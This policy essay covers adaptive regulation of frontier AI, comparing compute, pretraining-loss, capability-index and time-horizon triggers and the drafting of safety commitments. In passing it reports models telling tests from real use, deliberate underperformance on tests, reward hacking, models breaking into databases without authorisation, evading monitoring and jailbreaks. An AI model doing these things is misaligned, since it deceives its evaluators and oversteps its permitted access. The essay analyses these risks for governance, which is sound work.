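# Adaptive governance of growing AI capability: guardrails, incentives and shared infrastructure

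## Why AI rules need to change as capabilities grow

In adaptive governance, rule-makers plan in advance how they will review and change rules as evidence and technology develop. In most regulation, a legislature or agency studies a problem and writes a rule, which then stays in force until a visible disaster or a political fight forces a change. The United States has run a few adaptive programmes for decades, including ones for air pollution and aircraft safety. There is interest in doing the same for artificial intelligence because AI systems change so quickly that a rule that fits the best systems of one year may not fit those of the next.

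The rules discussed here mostly concern general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses that term for models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code. Developers train such a model by running it on an enormous body of data while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which engineers usually count in single arithmetic operations. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Laws define this class of models differently, and its membership keeps changing because newer models overtake a frontier model within about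 a year.

A model's abilities can't be read from its code, so developers and outside testers use capability evaluations to find out what it can do, such as finding flaws in software or coaching a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen. Regulators have to rely on these tests, although so far they work poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice, and they report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

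### Too early, then too late

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for law's failure to keep up with technology. The European Union took more than three years, from April 2021 to June 2024, to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law. Bengio and colleagues report that, over roughly one year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a human under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Later models can reliably finish much longer tasks.

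Rules written early can still become outdated. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance (Winter and Bullock, 2026), gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress meant the Act to regulate home taping in advance, but the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

David Collingridge gave the classic account of this difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its harms to choose good controls. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and those with a stake in it resist controls. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) describes the same pattern in American agencies and traces part of it to administrative law. An agency must gather a good deal of information before it may regulate, and meanwhile the young industry consolidates and gains political influence.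 The paper's examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars.

Collingridge's dilemma is real, but regulators have often got round it. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies have handled many hazards rather well since 1980. They started cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they could still do it because the pollutants were measurable and the tools for limiting them were familiar. Experts knew much less about how a catastrophe might unfold in nuclear power or civil aviation, but it helped that a few competent organisations ran the equipment and hardly anyone opposed strict control.

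Parson puts AI among the hard cases because the name covers a loose group of technologies whose risks depend on how people use them. Frontier models look somewhat easier to control. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so regulators have few companies to watch. Regulators lose that advantage once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned connection strengths, because nobody can recall them.

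In AI policy, this difficulty is now called the "evidence dilemma", the term Bengio and colleagues use. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, explains that a government that responds too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that delays may leave society open to serious harm. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds that bad rules can become entrenched too.

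They propose producing evidence faster. Under the Californian law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The results can inform later laws. Much evidence is already available. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that in the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation.

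### What makes governance adaptive

Evidence helps only if somebody has to act on it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, include this requirement in their definition of planned adaptation. Officials must commit beforehand to reconsider the policy from scratch, and someone must make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. Of the 32 American initiatives for revising rules that they examined, most of them on environment, health and safety, only five qualified.

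More than half of the cases were excluded because the reviews had apparently never happened or had addressed nothing substantive. Some of the rest showed "changing without learning", where an agency altered or dropped rules without finding out what effect those rules had had. Others showed "learning without changing". The federal highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but staff interviewed for the research knew of no study that had led to a revision.

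The fullest example of the five is the American standard for particulate matter, the dust and soot in the air. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the health research, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for extra research on particulates, organised as a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. As results came in, the agency shifted its attention from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5, because the smaller particles had the strongest link to illness. However, the EPA missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. The survey of the five examples was informal and covered one country. It shows that planned adaptation is feasible in high-stakes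 fields, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

The definition of adaptive governance excludes ad hoc amendment, in which a legislature reopens a law when a crisis forces it to. Requiring reports is not enough either. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law requires an annual report on whether it is out of date, yet "lacks updateability".

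Adaptive governance concerns how rules change, whereas light regulation concerns how strict they are. Thierer's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* describes a light approach, in which soft law, meaning informal and collaborative standards, fills the gap left by a slow Congress and overwhelmed agencies. An adaptive regime can start out strict and change in either direction; the EPA's reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others. Winter and Bullock take a position between the two: they would hold off on most restrictions for now but spend very heavily on the government's expertise and access to information, since recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing takes years.

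Regulators have mostly disliked the idea of planned adaptation, and some of their reasons are good. McCray and colleagues list them: it seems unfair to make a firm comply with a rule that may soon be relaxed, an agency that changes its mind looks weak, and money spent on old rules can't be spent on new ones. They also suspect that companies prefer a stable rule, even a poor one, to a better rule that changes.

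Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, raises a legal version of this worry. If officials can change rules at will, nobody can rely on the law, and enforcement may become arbitrary. The remedy is to set the procedure for changing rules in advance. Schrepel therefore checks whether laws require monitoring of their effects, define the signals for when to revise them, set out how to make the revision, and assign an institution to learn and propose changes.

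### Would broad wording be enough?

A lawyer might argue that a law written in general terms would be "future-proof", because courts and regulators could apply it to whatever engineers invent next. On this view, procedures for revising the law are unnecessary and would only add complexity.

Schrepel uses the history of the EU AI Act to explain why AI rules need to change. The drafters of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, such as healthcare, education or law enforcement, and set heavier duties for the riskier purposes. They intended these categories to stay fixed as the technology changed. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same model could offer a medical diagnosis, write a story or produce software, so it fell into several risk classes at once, and the draft could not classify it by purpose because it had no set purpose. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter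 that imposes duties on general-purpose models above a set level of computation, whatever their use.

Broadly worded rules can handle surprises within a category, but they fail when the category itself stops making sense. Schrepel adds that the act could be repaired only because it was still a draft. Leicht's essay *A Moving Target* (July 2025) describes a second failure soon afterwards. Developers began to get better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, so a threshold based on training compute was a poor fit for the new models.

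This is good evidence against the objection but weaker evidence for the usual kind of adaptive clause. Under the final act, the European Commission can update technical annexes by itself but cannot change the definition of an AI system, so another change as deep as the one in 2022 would still need new legislation. The episode supports a planned review that can revise the basic categories as well as the numbers.

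### Adaptation as the default, and the extreme risks

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper that covers subjects "from climate to AI", recommends adaptive regulation as the default for every emerging technology, because information is scarce at the beginning and the technology keeps changing. Periodic review lets regulators correct rules they made when they knew least. McCray and colleagues noticed in their cases that it also encourages research. People have little reason to pay for research on a question that officials have closed, but a set date for reopening it gives scientists and their funders a reason to study it.

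The George Washington paper also warns that people react to regulation by dodging it or turning against it, so it advises regulators to prepare to cope with some harms as well as try to prevent them. It treats extreme risks separately, because trial and error assumes that society survives the error and can undo the damage. Parson similarly cautions that letting control of car pollution lag and then catch up counts as success only where the environment can recover. For extreme risks, the George Washington paper advises specifying the possible outcomes first, then working through scenarios before any such outcome has occurred.

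Scholars disagree about how much regulators should restrict AI in the meantime. A note in Wiener's *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017) suggests that a risk of irreversible harm may justify acting first and studying afterwards. Parson also accepts broad early controls, provided regulators can later tighten or loosen them. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would make catastrophe less likely, because research would continue in authoritarian states and capable AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a war.

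Part of this disagreement is about whether rules ever loosen. Winter and Bullock think regulatory regimes are harder to change than most people expect. The EPA did relax some air standards after review, which is evidence against their view, but programmes like the EPA's are rare.

Leicht is sceptical of if-then rules, an apparent compromise in which legislators pass strict rules now that take effect only when AI reaches some measured level, because the condition will be either vague or easy to game. A vague condition might rest on the opinion of an expert panel, while a very specific one would let a developer avoid the rules by, for example, having a model underperform on the test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first. The measurement problem is more serious, because any adaptive regime needs a way to tell that things have changed.

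### Guardrails, incentives and shared infrastructure

The measures are of three kinds: guardrails, incentives and shared infrastructure. A guardrail is a rule that forbids an action or allows it only under stated conditions. Several developers in effect applied one to themselves in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. This kind of guardrail depends on the test, because an ability that the test misses won't trigger the safeguards. A developer also has a motive to interpret an ambiguous result favorably when its rivals are about to release, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

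An incentive is anything that changes what a developer gains or loses by acting safely. Liability, for example, gives a company a reason to spend money on preventing harm from its model, because it must pay for the harm the model does. But liability depends on establishing who was responsible, which Leicht notes becomes harder when AI agents act on their own. The company also pays only after the harm has happened, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. Even a developer that wants to avoid liability needs to know which precautions work, and its competitors may be withholding that knowledge.

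Shared infrastructure means the testing facilities, standards, computing resources and reporting systems that many developers and regulators use in common. A well-known example in aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every civil air accident in the United States. The board has issued well over 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. However, the board cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had all resisted fixes the board had proposed.

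Reporting systems also depend on people having a reason to report. The US Food and Drug Administration long ran a programme for catching bad reactions to newly approved medicines, which McCray and colleagues judged weak. A busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment, and then take the trouble to report the reaction.

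## Choosing the measure that triggers stricter rules

An adaptive regime needs a trigger, the measured quantity or event that brings a stricter obligation into force, and a threshold, the value at which the obligation begins. Nobody knows how to measure danger directly, so laws and company policies use substitutes that are supposed to rise with it. A useful substitute gives warning while there is still time to act, is hard for developers to manipulate, and can be checked by someone outside the company. No candidate does well on all three, and the ones that warn earliest tend to be the least exact.

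### Training compute

Existing laws mostly base their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, and California's frontier AI law uses the same figure.

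Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of connection strengths in the model, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion connection strengths on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer knows months ahead that the model will cross the European threshold and stay under the American one. Regulators can check the developer's figure against chip purchases and cloud computing bills without access to the model.

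A compute threshold becomes less reliable over time because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that attaches duties to individual models above 10^26 would miss those models. Lowering the threshold would cover them, but also many weaker models from less efficient developers. Public estimates of the Claude models' compute had typically been too high, so outsiders evidently can't establish the figure without the developer's records.

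Developers can also move compute out of the count. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. This avoids the threshold unless the rule also counts the compute used to train the large model. Developers can also let the finished model use more compute when answering, a change that Leicht thought had made training thresholds a poor fit.

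A regulator could instead limit the compute that a whole company uses to make AI more capable. A workable definition of these "capabilities activities" would include pretraining, later stages of training, the production of synthetic training data and the many small experiments that researchers run to find better methods. It would exclude serving customers and safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities work, because a study of why a model cheats on its training tasks may also show how to train a better model, and a company near its limit would be tempted to classify such work as safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, among other things, but an outside auditor would still have to check which category each project belongs in.

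### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

A more direct measure is how well the model has learned to predict. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss is its average error on text that the developer kept out of the training data:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the n tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number. At a loss of 0.99, perplexity is about 2.7, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, perplexity is about 2.1. A lower loss means better predictions, so the stricter rules apply when loss falls below the threshold.

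In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure for the industry. The post included the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies normally keep secret. He argues that pretraining produces a model's general intelligence and that other techniques mostly harness it. Loss should therefore track broad ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test, and it should work no matter how much of the research AI does itself.

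The earliest published figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models became much stronger at mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. The proposal calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

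A limit based on pretraining loss may give much less warning than the older trend suggests. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and under five months at the newer one. The loss was measured on a small held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, and at least one critic, Toby Ord, suspected that the bend was an artefact of the measurement. But even if the true acceleration is half as large, a regulator who planned on the old trend would be badly late.

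Kaplan replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In the reply, Kaplan calls loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but raises several objections to basing a limit on it.

The main problem with using loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. This stage has brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate, since a company could rearrange training so that the reported number looks worse while the final model is as strong as before. And if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning instead. That may be the more dangerous way to make progress, because a model trained on rewards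 can learn to get the reward without doing what its developer meant. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already admitted some of the same weaknesses, including that written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss, and had also asked for "other measurements". Neither wants a limit on loss alone, but they disagree about how much a limit can rely on it.

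Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models compress a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8. A limit at 0.9 would stop only the company whose model uses 1,250 tokens. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead removes this difference. The companies would also have to use the same test text, and an outside body would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it. At present each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

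### The same models under two rules

Kaplan's figures make it possible to see what difference the choice of measure makes. They compare loss with a composite capability index, which turns results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known public version, and Anthropic calculates its own variant with internal tests added. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

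1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the test, and a a number for how sharply that test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so not every model has to take every test.

The table uses figures for four OpenAI models from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. One rule applies to any model with a loss of 0.89 or less, and the other applies to any model with an index score of 140 or more.

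| Model | Loss | Index score | Loss rule applies? | Index rule applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The rules give different results for every model except the weakest. Moving the loss threshold doesn't help. At 0.903 the rule would cover o3 but not o1, and at 0.904 it would cover all four models, including GPT-4o. No threshold on loss can separate o1 from GPT-4o, because the 15.5-point gap between them came after pretraining.

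Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are another example, with nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. The index rule applies only to 3.7 Sonnet, while any rule based on loss would have to treat all three roughly alike.

The models in this example date from 2024 and early 2025, when most progress came from reinforcement learning, so it is the worst case for using loss as a measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. A loss threshold would have given little warning in the earlier period but might give much more now.

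In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among models with published weights, index scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once a limit has pushed all of a company's effort into other kinds of training.

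Index scores are also imprecise, which matters for models near the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores exactly 140, the threshold itself. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If GPT-4.5 had a similar range, its upper end would be above 140 and the rule might apply after all. A law has to specify which end of the range counts. The cautious choice is the upper end, because the developer can then narrow the range by paying for more testing.

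Anyone with access to a released model can check most of its score. Before release, outsiders depend on the developer for the score, which is available only after most of the training is over. Deliberate underperformance, which Leicht feared under if-then rules, is possible here too. Kaplan thinks it would hurt a developer more than manipulating loss would, presumably because customers look at the same scores.

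Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes this happening to MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores could hardly go higher, and companies stopped reporting them. An index can stay useful if somebody keeps adding harder tests, but the threshold then depends on how well the new tests fit the old scale. Because the index is an average, a model could also stay under the threshold while being dangerously good at one thing.

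### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to explain to a legislator. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, roughly along this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, b is how steeply the model's success rate drops as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

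Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually equal or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

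AI models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which probably explains much of the gap. A trigger that relied only on checkable tasks would exaggerate what AI can do in research that takes judgment, and might then fail to detect when AI got better at it.

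The measure has become less precise as models have improved. Long tasks are scarce, and paying experts to spend days on each one is expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, its few failures give little evidence of where its limit is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was over it.

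Choices about method also matter more in these conditions. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A company facing a legal threshold based on such an estimate would have good grounds to contest it in court. The law would do better to name a version of the test and fix the method beforehand, although a fixed test stops being useful sooner.

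### Tests for particular dangers

The measures so far are all proxies for general ability. A test for a specific dangerous capability is much closer to the actual harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps in making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much more often the helped group succeeds. Several developers rely on tests of this kind in their safety frameworks, the published documents in which they say what they test for and how they will respond to the results.

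This is the most exact trigger and also the slowest. It needs a nearly finished model, and a trial with human subjects takes weeks or months. Outside specialists can repeat it if the developer gives them access, but some of the details are too dangerous to publish. Poor prompting or a model that recognises the test can produce a falsely low result. If novices succeed with the model's help, that's good evidence of danger, but if they fail, the test may simply have underestimated the model. For severe harms, it therefore makes sense for regulators to apply the stricter rule when testers can't rule the capability out, instead of waiting until they have demonstrated it.

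Such tests also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Pachocki argues for using loss as the measure partly because the next level may bring abilities that nobody is testing for.

### The developer's size and spending

A law can set its threshold by company instead of by model. California's law does this in part, placing heavier duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is over $500 million. Accountants already audit revenue, and it changes slowly enough that a company can tell a year or more ahead that it will cross the threshold. Duties on the company can also cover models it never releases and the experiments it runs between models, which matters if the most capable systems stay inside the company for months.

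Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a young company can raise billions and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Spending on AI research is a better measure, but there is no standard way to decide which salaries and computers count, and companies could move spending to partners. A threshold based on either revenue or spending would miss a small team that found a much cheaper method or modified a published model. For now, the cost of developing a leading system keeps most such teams away from the frontier, but this gap will matter more if efficiency keeps improving.

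### Tightening the rules when progress speeds up

The measures above track how far one model or company has advanced. A regulator could also track how fast the whole industry is advancing, and one proposal for doing so draws on bank regulation.

Banks tend to lend too freely in a boom and too little in a slump. Under the Basel III rules, which regulators drew up after the 2008 financial crisis, national authorities can make banks hold extra capital, called a counter-cyclical buffer, while credit is growing unusually fast. The usual guide is the ratio of credit to national income. The suggested buffer starts to rise from zero when the ratio is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and rises steadily to a maximum of 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. In a slump the authorities release the buffer so that banks can keep lending. The Bank of England did this in March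 2020, cutting the required buffer from 1% to zero.

For AI, the regulator would compare the recent growth of a capability index with its long-run trend. During a surge, the regulator could require every frontier developer to test more often or keep a wider margin below each threshold. This approach responds to surprises because the regulator can see that progress has sped up without knowing which dangerous ability comes next. The pace also matters because evaluators can't check models as carefully when a new one arrives every few weeks.

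Evidence suggests that surges happen and that a regulator could detect them, though not quickly. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, but establishing this took a long run of later results. Measurements inside companies might give earlier notice. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If rules were set to tighten at 1.5 times the old rate, that threshold would fall inside the range. Anthropic had also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders couldn't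 determine whether the threshold had been passed.

The comparison with banks has limits. Regulators normally give banks up to twelve months' notice of a higher buffer. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time, so the stricter requirements would have to be ready in advance and take effect almost at once. A trend that includes the surge is also a problem, because it soon catches up with the faster pace and the gap closes even though progress is as fast as ever. Using a fixed historical rate instead would avoid this.

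Releasing the buffer is harder to justify for AI. The buffer has served its purpose when a credit boom ends, but powerful models still exist when AI progress slows. A slowdown is a reason to test less often, but not to remove the safeguards on a model that can help make a weapon.

### Combining an early trigger with a later one

Because the early measures are crude and the exact ones come late, a sensible design uses an early measure to decide which companies to examine and a late one to decide which rules apply. A company might register with the regulator when its research spending or planned compute passes a fairly low level, and its duties then should be light, such as giving notice and arranging for tests. Stricter obligations would come later, based on the index, the time horizon and the tests for particular dangers.

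The early threshold should be low because later tests can't catch the models it misses. If it picks up 90% of the dangerous models and the later tests catch 90% of those, the two together catch only 81%. A false alarm at the early stage leads to some paperwork and a round of testing, while a miss means that nobody examines the model at all. The regulator also needs a way to review a model that is under the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users.

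With several measures of general ability, it is safer to apply stricter rules when any one of them passes its threshold than to wait until all of them do. In the example from Kaplan's figures, a rule that applied at a loss of 0.89 or an index score of 140 would cover o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 and leave out only GPT-4o. A developer trying to avoid the rule would have to manipulate both numbers.

The exact tests take time, and the model or its successor may improve meanwhile. This gives a simple way to build the pace of progress into the threshold. If a regulator is worried about a time horizon of H hours, testing takes m months and horizons double every d months, testing should begin at

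H × 2^(−m/d)

Suppose the level of concern is 40 hours and testing takes three months. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally estimated, testing should begin at about 30 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it should begin at about 22 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

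## Writing obligations that tighten at each threshold

After choosing a trigger, a regulator or company has to write down what changes when a model reaches the threshold. The usual form is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before development or release continues. Developers' safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments, with heavier duties at higher capability levels. Vague wording in a commitment can leave the developer free to do what it would have done anyway.

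### A weak commitment and a strong one

Outsiders can check a commitment only if it specifies the condition, the test for it, the safeguard, the deadline, who decides, and what happens if the safeguard isn't ready. A weak promise about models that can break into computer systems might read:

> If a model reaches critical cyber capability, we will put appropriate safeguards in place before release, taking into account what other developers are doing.

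A strong version of the same promise might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> An evaluator appointed by the regulator will test each frontier model every four weeks during training, and again before our staff use it. The evaluator will get the best available tools and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If the model breaks into any of ten well-protected systems without human help, or the evaluator cannot rule out that it could, we will stop training and using it within 24 hours, except to test and secure it. We will resume when the evaluator confirms that skilled attackers tried for 500 hours and failed to defeat our safeguards. If that takes more than 90 days, the regulator will decide what happens to the model. We may change these terms with six months' notice, but not for a model already in testing.

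The weak version doesn't define "critical", so the developer can decide after seeing the results that they fall short of it. It doesn't mention a test either, so a careless test would satisfy it. In a review of its first year under its own framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason in writing. The company thought this probably hadn't hidden much capability. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

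The words "before release" exempt everything the company does with the model in-house. A model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as researchers start running it, which may be months before customers get access.

"Appropriate" lets the developer choose the safeguard. A number is better, but it has to be the right number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a report on a model with advanced hacking abilities, gives results for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in these tests, and its predecessor refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through at least once with probability

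1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

This is a reason to set the standard by how long skilled attackers keep failing, as the strong version does, rather than by a refusal rate. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals.

The weak version also leaves the decision to executives who want to release the model, and its last clause lets them drop a safeguard because a rival has none.

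The strong version would sometimes stop work on a harmless model, and few evaluators have the skill to do the testing. It fixes who does the testing and how hard they try, but lets the evaluator choose the ten systems because fixed tests go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one.

### What the frameworks share

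METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some kind of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, although a threshold is of little use without that commitment.

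Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common dangers on the lists. Google DeepMind adds misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and manipulation. Cohere and NVIDIA pay more attention to risks in particular uses, such as unlawful discrimination. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because the science of testing is still young.

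Thresholds that look alike can measure a model against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google DeepMind compares the model with having no generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model that only matches what a rival already offers may not count. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold in place as the industry advances, because if the baseline rises with each new release, every company can truthfully report that its own model adds little while the total danger grows.

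The frameworks also differ in when duties begin. OpenAI's has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

METR counted Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to make those promises depend on what its competitors do. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

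### What developers did at the thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security and separate AI classifiers that block dangerous requests. Earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that misuse for biological weapons was more likely to come through a jailbreak than through theft of the model. That is plausible, but a company shouldn't be able to edit a standard days before it has to meet it.

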